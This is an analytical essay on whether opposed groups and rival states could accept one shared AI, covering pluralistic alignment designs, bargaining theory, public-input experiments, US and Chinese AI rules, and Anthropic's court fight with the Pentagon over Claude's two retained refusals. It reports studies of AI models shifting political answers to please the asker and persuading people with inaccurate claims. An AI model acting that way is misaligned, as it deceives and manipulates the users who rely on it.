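### Three ways to make room for disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an AI could reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away. Suppose someone asks whether religious law should govern marriage. An "Overton" model sets out all the reasonable positions. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable.) A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a devout Muslim's or a secular liberal's. A distributional model matches the spread of views in a population, so if 30 per cent of people say yes, it says yes in 30 per cent of its answers.

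Under each design, someone must decide which positions are reasonable, which perspectives users may request, or which population the model should match, and a faction might want to control that decision. It can also be hard to tell whether a design works. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its answers when a user asks for a certain perspective and still misrepresent the people who hold it.

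A faction that mainly wants its views heard, or its own members well served, could be satisfied with any of the three kinds of pluralism. A faction that wants to govern other people is harder to satisfy. Under Overton pluralism, the AI would present the faction's case fairly, along with the case against it. Distributional pluralism would give the faction influence in proportion to its numbers, which might satisfy a large majority but not a small vanguard. Steerable pluralism would give the faction an AI that argues as it does, but would also give the people it hopes to rule an AI that argues as they do.

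Steerable pluralism could satisfy such a faction if the faction chose the AI's values for everyone it governed. For example, a government might accept a shared AI that let it fix the settings for all users inside its borders. Two governments that didn't want each other's territory could coexist on those terms, though their dissidents would have to live with settings they oppose. If both governments wanted to rule the same people, no choice of settings would satisfy both.

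The economist Amartya Sen proved a theorem about preferences of this kind, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* also applies it to RLHF. Suppose a controversial film will be shown in a devout country, in its secular neighbour, or in neither. The devout country most wants it shown in neither, but would rather show it to its own steadfast citizens than let its impressionable neighbours watch it. The secular country most wants it shown in the devout country, but would rather show it at home than have it shown in neither.

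Suppose a devout country and a secular country each decide whether to show a film. The devout one won't show it and the secular one will, but both would have preferred that the devout country show it instead. Sen proved that no rule can always give at least two people the final say over one private matter each and also always respect unanimous preferences. The difficulty would disappear if each country cared only about what happened at home, but factions that want to govern others also care about what happens elsewhere.

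Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, expect people to go on disagreeing like this. They argue that some disagreements survive education and long reflection, and they reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree. They say proposals such as CEV assume this. They also share Gabriel's worry about imposing one set of values on everyone.

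This criticism is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who wanted the AI to stop if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic. But Leibo and colleagues also argue that people can live in peace without agreeing on values. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of society as a patchwork quilt, stitched together by courts, legislatures and customs. People who lose a court case may comply because they accept the procedure, because the state would force them to, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues propose many specialised AI systems instead of one. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and users, companies and regulators would share authority over them.

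Most of these arrangements work best inside a country. Leibo and colleagues mention that the US federal government enforced school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in Brown v. Board of Education, but nobody could enforce a ruling on a nuclear power in that way. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that a shared wish to survive would unite everyone, since some cultures put sacred values above survival and any definite plan raises the question of who would bear the burden. They regard the concentration of overwhelming power in one party or coalition as the fundamental danger, and a state that races for a decisive strategic advantage is seeking such power. Their patchwork could keep the peace only while no state could win outright.

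### Bargaining and the fallback point

States that will never share values can still strike a bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation between two parties. Each party has a fallback, which is what it expects to get if talks fail. Nash's rule is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. He proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it leaves no joint gain unused, it treats parties in identical positions identically, its result doesn't depend on the units each party uses to measure its benefits, and its result stays the same if unchosen options are removed.

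Suppose two states, North and South, have 10 units to divide, and each expects 2 if talks fail. If North gets x, the product of their gains from a deal is (x − 2)(8 − x), which is largest at x = 5, so they split the units 5 and 5. If North races ahead before the talks, so that without a deal it expects 5 and South expects 1, the product becomes (x − 5)(9 − x). This is largest at x = 7, so North gets 7 and South gets 3.

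Each state still gains 2 over its fallback, and South is right to accept, because 3 is better than 1. But the bargain, though it looks fair, rewards North for what it did before negotiating. In this example, North's share is always 5 plus half the difference between the two fallbacks. Lowering South's fallback by one unit through sabotage therefore helps North exactly as much as raising its own by one unit. A rival formula by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which considers the most that each side could hope for, also gives 7 and 3.

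Suppose also that a state loses 1 unit by racing, and that the two states' fallbacks stay equal if both race. The table shows what each state has left, with North listed first.

| | South holds back | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North holds back | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| North races | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

North and South each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 4 instead of 5. They race even though each is certain that the talks will succeed and that neither will ever have to use its fallback.

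The states could agree to ignore recent gains and bargain from their earlier fallbacks of 2 and 2. North would then get 5, the same as it now expects without a deal. If its lead grew any larger, it would do better to reject the deal.

### Equal weight for every person

Giving every person equal weight, wherever they live, would remove this reward for racing, because more computing power would no longer bring a larger share. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that some writers on alignment use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that an AI's goal must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, numbers that represent how much each person values each outcome. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so making them equal is a further moral choice.

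Equal weights also need a common scale for utilities. If a faction persuades the designers that its members feel everything ten times as strongly as other people, it gets ten times the influence. Designers could prevent this by fitting everyone's utilities to a scale from 0 to 1, but a faction that hardly cares would then count as much as one that cares desperately. Nash's solution doesn't need a common scale, because changing the scale on which one side measures its benefits does not change the result.

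A small state in the lead has the most to lose from equal weights. If South has four times as many people as North, an equal share per person gives North 2 of the 10 units. North's fallback is 5, so it refuses, even though both states would accept any deal that gives North between 5 and 9. An equal share per state would give North 5, which only matches its fallback. North might accept that, but each of its citizens would then count as much as four people in South.

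Fear of a disaster would lower North's fallback, but only a strong fear would change North's answer. If the fallback of 5 assumes no accidents, and a disaster would leave North with nothing, the fallback drops to 2 only when North puts the chance of disaster at 60 per cent.

Equal weight does not protect every faction, either. If a policy gives nine-tenths of people a gain of 2 each and everyone else a loss of 10 each, the total is positive, and an AI that maximised the sum would adopt it. Designers could add a floor, so that no faction ended up worse off than it would have been without a deal. But a state can race to improve what it would get without a deal, and so raise its own floor.

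## Experiments and surveys on whether opposed groups accept the same AI

The theorems show how badly a shared AI could serve opposed groups whose wishes for it clash, but not how often those wishes clash. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out by asking people to write an AI's rules, judge statements an AI drafted for them, and rate an AI's answers to political questions. The results are more encouraging than the theorems, though most come from the United States and Britain.

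### Rules written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. The model uses each principle to choose between possible answers, for example by picking the more respectful one. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained an experimental model on a list that came from the public instead. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people with no familiarity with generative AI. The participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own once they had voted on 30. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant suggestions, 275 statements remained.

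The researchers used software to sort participants into two camps by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one camp that agreed with it by the share of the other, rather than by counting total votes. If everyone in the larger camp and half of the smaller camp agreed with a statement, it would have more than 80 per cent support overall but score only 0.5. The cut-off for keeping a statement was about 0.72, which required roughly 85 per cent support in both camps, or more in one to make up for less in the other.

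*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection holds for a faction too small for the software to identify as a separate camp. But either of the two camps could block a statement the other strongly supported, which is more protection than most voting rules give.

The participants mostly agreed, and the median statement scored 0.70. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were already in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine measures.

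Huang and colleagues tested how closely each model's opinions matched those of American political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group than the company's model, which they think is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. Conservatives and liberals might both accept such a model, but only because it doesn't take a position on their disagreements.

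The selection rule has a similar effect because it discards statements that divide people and leaves principles few oppose, such as being respectful. Popular principles can still conflict, and the researchers left the model to choose between them. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow individual principles.

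In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, at 79 pages. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes the company's description of it as an account of "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior".

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of several contentious prompts, and an OpenAI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The figure may slightly overstate how well the rules match people's views, because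 OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences. Participants also had to read English, which excludes most people in China and Russia.

The public's input was advisory, and OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to make to the rules. They adopted some, deferred others and set others aside as wrong in principle or impractical.

The same participants also explained what they wanted from each answer. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 of their criteria for 986 prompts, and many of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, which they warn often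 reflects the dominant views among the participants. Its criteria for the Senegal prompt don't mention Islam.

### Common ground drafted by a machine

An AI could also help opponents find wording that they all accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and another predicts how strongly the members will endorse each draft. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner. The machine then writes new versions, and the group compares the best of them with the earlier winner.

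Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their 5,734 UK participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Many also changed their views after the discussion and moved closer together. The machine's lead was modest, however. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred its statements.

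A small faction would care more about how the machine treated minorities. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review by researchers who worked on the machine, the machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The drafts it revised in response to the group's criticisms tended to give the minority more than its proportional share. This should reassure small factions, but it might annoy large ones if they noticed it.

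The participants had little at stake, though, because nobody had to carry out what the group agreed. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes one part of the experiment, a virtual citizens' assembly in which groups of four or five people spent about 15 minutes on each of nine questions. A negotiator who accepts a statement about a border has to defend it at home to people who may lose their houses. Wording that wins approval may also be vague enough for each side to read it in its own way, and selecting statements for approval does not filter out such wording.

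Some critics object to the search for consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may undermine the free exchange it is meant to support. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, goal and method of combining opinions builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. A suspicious faction would probably worry more about Palomo Hernández's criticism, because a rival could be the one making those choices.

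Approval ratings for such a machine leave out people who refuse to use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports on a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI helped to run it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. The study measured people's existing attitudes, since it did not test anything an AI had written. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that there is relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

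### Whether people see the answers as biased

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected ordinary chatbot answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without being told which models wrote them, and judged their political slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven.

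Participants saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, even though xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. They could not reliably distinguish the models of Google or the Chinese company DeepSeek from neutral ones. So a model from a foreign developer need not seem biased, at least to people who don't know who made it. But the questions were about American politics, and an American who finds a Chinese model fair on school vouchers may still not want its advice on Taiwan.

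Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers gave more space to both sides and expressed more uncertainty, and participants thought they were less biased and of higher quality. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the perceived left-wing bias fell most among Republicans. However, whoever controls the model can easily delete the instruction.

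Hall acknowledges that neutrality has limits. Users can consider a factually wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased, and neutrality can also favour the status quo. He sees some merit in letting people choose among models with different politics, since nobody would then feel that one company was dictating values to everyone, but he worries that people would hear only what they already believe.

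In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less people on each side approve of an AI's answer when it treats their opponents fairly. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, provided that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They took questions on 20 divisive American issues, mostly from Reddit posts, and had AI models generate 1,600 answers. Some were the models' default answers, others argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

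The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response". All four kinds of answer come from the same OpenAI model.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives both cases | 0.68 | 0.69 |
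| Default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

If these scores measured how much each side valued an AI, they would support the acceptability claim. Conservatives would lose only 0.06 by accepting the balanced answer instead of their own, but 0.27 if the liberals' AI won. Either side would have to be more than about 78 per cent sure of winning to prefer a fight over the AI to sharing a balanced one. The threshold would be higher still if it included what each side would lose in the fight itself.

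Responses on some issues differed sharply from the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the answer included both sides. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent. The answers were equally balanced on these issues, but some people objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". The models also got lower ratings when the question itself was politically charged, and people often phrase questions that way on the issues they care about most.

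### Approving of an answer and giving up power

Approval ratings of an AI's answers, however large the sample, are limited evidence of whether opposed groups would accept a shared AI with real power. A balanced answer about abortion can give each side a paragraph, but an AI that governed would have to decide whether a particular woman may have an abortion. People who rated the balanced answer highly might be furious at either decision. Participants could also close the window and forget what they had read, but they could not escape a government so easily.

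People seem to care about who is in charge of an AI as well as how it behaves. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked endings to a sentence about how to make AI safe for the public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that they wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. Someone with these views could like every answer an AI gives and still oppose letting its maker run it unsupervised. The survey covered only Americans, so it can't show whether they would trust a Chinese regulator, or whether people in China would trust an American one.

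Governments also have different interests from a representative sample of citizens. The liberals and conservatives in these studies live under the same constitution and would share the damage if their country lost a war. A defence minister has to ask what a foreign AI would do in a crisis, which an average rating of 0.68 on domestic controversies does not measure. If citizens liked a shared AI, a democratic government might find it easier to join the project, but its generals could still advise against it. A government that does not face elections could ignore public opinion.

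### When approval is itself a reason for suspicion

Trust in an AI also depends on what people hear about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a short conversation. Before it began, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

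ChatGPT persuaded people 28 per cent less when they had seen the strongest warning, although its instructions were the same in every conversation. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. People who had seen the warning also wrote and argued back more. A politician could therefore damage an impartial AI's reputation with a few sentences and a picture. Still, ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect, and the warning's effect may wear off as people use the AI.

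Other factions may worry instead that people will trust an AI too much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again.

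The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The AIs still moved people 4.6 points further on average. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of those who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much in donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did, after allowing for what people would have given anyway.

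The AIs seem to have won largely by giving people more information. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI's messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Most people would therefore not notice from reading the conversations that an AI was misleading them.

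Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation is unlikely to turn a country against its government. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the real consequences may depend on how often they do. They also point out that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best AI, its supplier can favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A state that let its citizens rely on a rival's AI would let the rival make that decision.

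An AI can also win approval by agreeing with whoever is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports an experiment on six models with 30,990 responses. All six leaned left on three standard tests, but their answers shifted considerably when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. If an AI tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear, both may call it fair even though they have judged different answers.

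Opposed groups might therefore rate an AI highly because it serves them all, or because it is good at winning people over. A security service could reasonably treat growing fondness for a foreign AI among its country's citizens as a warning.

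## How governments have responded to the values of deployed AI systems

A government that dislikes a chatbot's politics can ban it or refuse to buy it. The United States sets political conditions for the language models its federal agencies buy, and China sets them for the models its public uses. Both ask for accuracy and object to discrimination by race or sex, but they differ over which political ideas an AI should keep out of its answers.

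### What the United States will buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it is a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

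The order gives three examples of what Trump wanted to stop. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, although it made such images about people of other races. A third responded that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

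Hardly anyone would defend those Vikings as historically accurate, but DEI is the only dogma the order names, and most of its defenders are Trump's opponents. The order also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it associates with distorted output. If a model mentions systemic racism when someone asks why house prices differ between two neighbourhoods, the parties may disagree about whether the answer is truthful or preachy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, "and neither do other countries". He treated his own side's idea of neutrality as everyone's, as the al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's story treated Islam.

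The neutrality principle has a large exception that lets developers build in ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show they have been open about such judgments by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The order discourages agencies from demanding the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model.

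The White House Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every vendor has to supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as how the model answered matched pairs of political questions. They can ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules.

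Agencies therefore judge models largely by their vendors' paperwork. They do not have to test the models themselves, and there is no pass mark. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these requirements on to its own buyers in May.

The guidance does not apply to national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It also does not cover what companies sell to the public. A foreign government worried about American military AI would learn nothing from a vendor's compliance.

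### What China allows its public to use

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any service that generates text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Laboratories and companies that do not offer their systems to the public are exempt.

In China, providers of generative AI must uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of virtues that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. Their systems must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, encourages separatism, harms the nation's image or spreads false and harmful information. Providers must also work to prevent discrimination based on characteristics such as ethnicity, faith, nationality and sex.

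A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can ask where its training data came from and how its staff labelled it. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, or prosecution if the company has committed a crime.

The national standard that supports these assessments, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including eight violations of the socialist values and nine forms of discrimination. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in those two groups, and update it every month. They must also reject any source of training data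 if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy".

A model can't pass by refusing to talk about politics. Developers must keep another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set pass marks for refusals in an earlier version of the rules, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The American public's version of Claude avoided trouble by declining to give opinions more often, whereas a Chinese chatbot has to discuss the political system while staying within the permitted limits.

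A model could reach these pass marks while getting every question on subversion wrong. Suppose a developer's bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about subversion. A random sample of 1,000, the minimum in the 2024 rules, would include about 25 of those, so a model that got them all wrong could still score 97.5 per cent. It could pass the refusal test in the same way, because a sample of 300 might contain only 12 questions on subversion, or 4 per cent. Chinese officials seem very unlikely to accept such a model, and providers must correct and report any illegal content they find. Companies must reach the minimum score before officials use their own judgment. The American researchers who translated the 2025 standard doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

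### One model for both governments

Most questions people ask a chatbot would raise no conflict between the two sets of rules. A model that fixes code or explains a blood test can satisfy both governments. Even on politics, a Chinese developer has little reason to slant answers about American school vouchers. That may help explain why the Americans in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall could not reliably distinguish DeepSeek's answers from neutral ones. DeepSeek was among the companies that helped draft the Chinese standard.

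Suppose someone asks for the best arguments for and against Taiwanese independence. An American agency would expect an even-handed answer that gives both. A Chinese company would have to worry that giving the arguments in favour amounts to inciting separatism. The rules don't define how much explanation counts as incitement, so a cautious company would have its model leave those arguments out or refuse to answer. Factual questions can be just as difficult. Under the American principle, a model asked how many people died when the army cleared Tiananmen Square in 1989 should give the best evidence and state how uncertain it is. In China the same answer might count as harming the nation's image.

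No single set of answers would satisfy both governments on such questions, but one company could sell two versions of a model. Adding a filter to the Chinese version would not be enough, because the 90 per cent test applies to the model's unprocessed output. The company would probably have to train that version differently. An American agency could ask about changes made for a foreign government, but the company could reply that the American version had none. The guidance also does not make such changes a reason to reject a model.

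Two versions would work much like the steerable models discussed earlier, with each government choosing the settings for its own territory. The rules make this possible because Washington is regulating its own purchases and Beijing is regulating services to the mainland public. Neither government is using its rules to decide what people in the other country may read.

But a model that satisfied both governments would still not be impartially aligned. Apart from the Chinese provisions on discrimination by nationality, neither government's rules cover how an AI should treat foreigners, and neither government requires it to refuse to help attack them. A company could pass every test in both countries and still sell each army a system to use against the other.

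Governments also care about where a model comes from. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, proposed a standard contract clause for AI. The original draft banned all AI components that foreign entities had made, developed or controlled, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A new draft in June replaced the ban with a preference for language models from companies incorporated in the United States. The 2024 Chinese rules required any provider that built its service on another company's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. The Interim Measures also allow officials to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Even a foreign model with faultless answers would therefore be at a disadvantage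 in US government purchasing and would need official acceptance in China.

### A company that kept two refusals

Armies care less about an AI's opinions than about whether it follows orders, and some developers want their models to refuse certain orders. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed across the political spectrum and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly asks its models to treat political questions objectively, and the 2025 version rules out using them for mass surveillance. Trump's order gives vendors some credit for publishing such documents. But Anthropic ended up in court when it tried to keep its own limits in a military contract.

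NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Talks about putting Claude on the department's own AI platform broke down that September. According to a later court filing by Anthropic, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department had been using Claude under a special policy for government customers but now insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to give up every restriction except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

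The department would not accept even these two. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, it held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how. There is a good democratic argument for this view, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. Commanders also have practical reasons to avoid depending on a system that might refuse an order during a battle.

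Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military, not private companies, should make operational decisions, and said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If it meant this, accepting the limits would not have stopped it from doing anything it planned. The two sides were arguing about who had the right to set those limits.

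On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials had traditionally reserved this designation for foreign adversaries. Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

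### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time.

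In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and made the block permanent. She accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor, but found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* describes some of her reasons. She did not think people who feared sabotage would behave as officials had. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply its technology. Officials had also kept discussing possible work with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

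Lin also rejected the government's technical argument that Anthropic might keep secret access to Claude after installing it in a national security system. She found that the company had no such access, and she considered Claude no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April declined to suspend the designation made under the other law. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

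On 25 September the court upheld that designation two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

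Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the judges had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The worry has some force, because every software company decides what its product will and won't do. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably hear the case, since it has overturned similar rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

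The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

### Whether a state wants an AI that can refuse it

If Lin is right that officials used the blacklisting to punish a critic, it is poor evidence of how states feel about AIs that refuse orders. The department's demand to allow all lawful uses is better evidence. According to Anthropic, the department made it in September 2025, months before the blacklisting.

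Civilian officials also sought the same freedom. An early version of the GSA's contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the clause would override vendors' safety policies. Yet a few months earlier, the White House budget office had told agencies to collect those same policies on acceptable use. The GSA dropped the broad licence from its June draft, so even a single administration had not settled on a position.

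Despite its demands, the military kept using Claude in a war after calling it a risk, and officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos. A government may tolerate an AI that refuses some orders if that AI is better than the alternatives. But it will probably look for a replacement that obeys, and other companies have an incentive to offer one.

A government that demands all lawful uses of an AI might still accept the refusals of illegal or unconstitutional orders that Shulman and Barak recommend. A rival state would gain little from these refusals, since American law does not forbid the US Navy to track another country's missile submarines.

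Anthropic's own limits would not have protected a rival state much either. The ban on surveillance protected Americans, and Amodei defended the ban on autonomous weapons partly by arguing that they might malfunction. Claude could have helped plan an attack on a foreign country without breaking either rule, as long as people made the decisions to kill. An impartially aligned AI would refuse far more than these two rules prohibited, often for the sake of foreigners. If the Pentagon would not accept two limits on things it said it had no plans to do, it is unlikely to accept an AI that weighs an enemy's interests against the Pentagon's orders.

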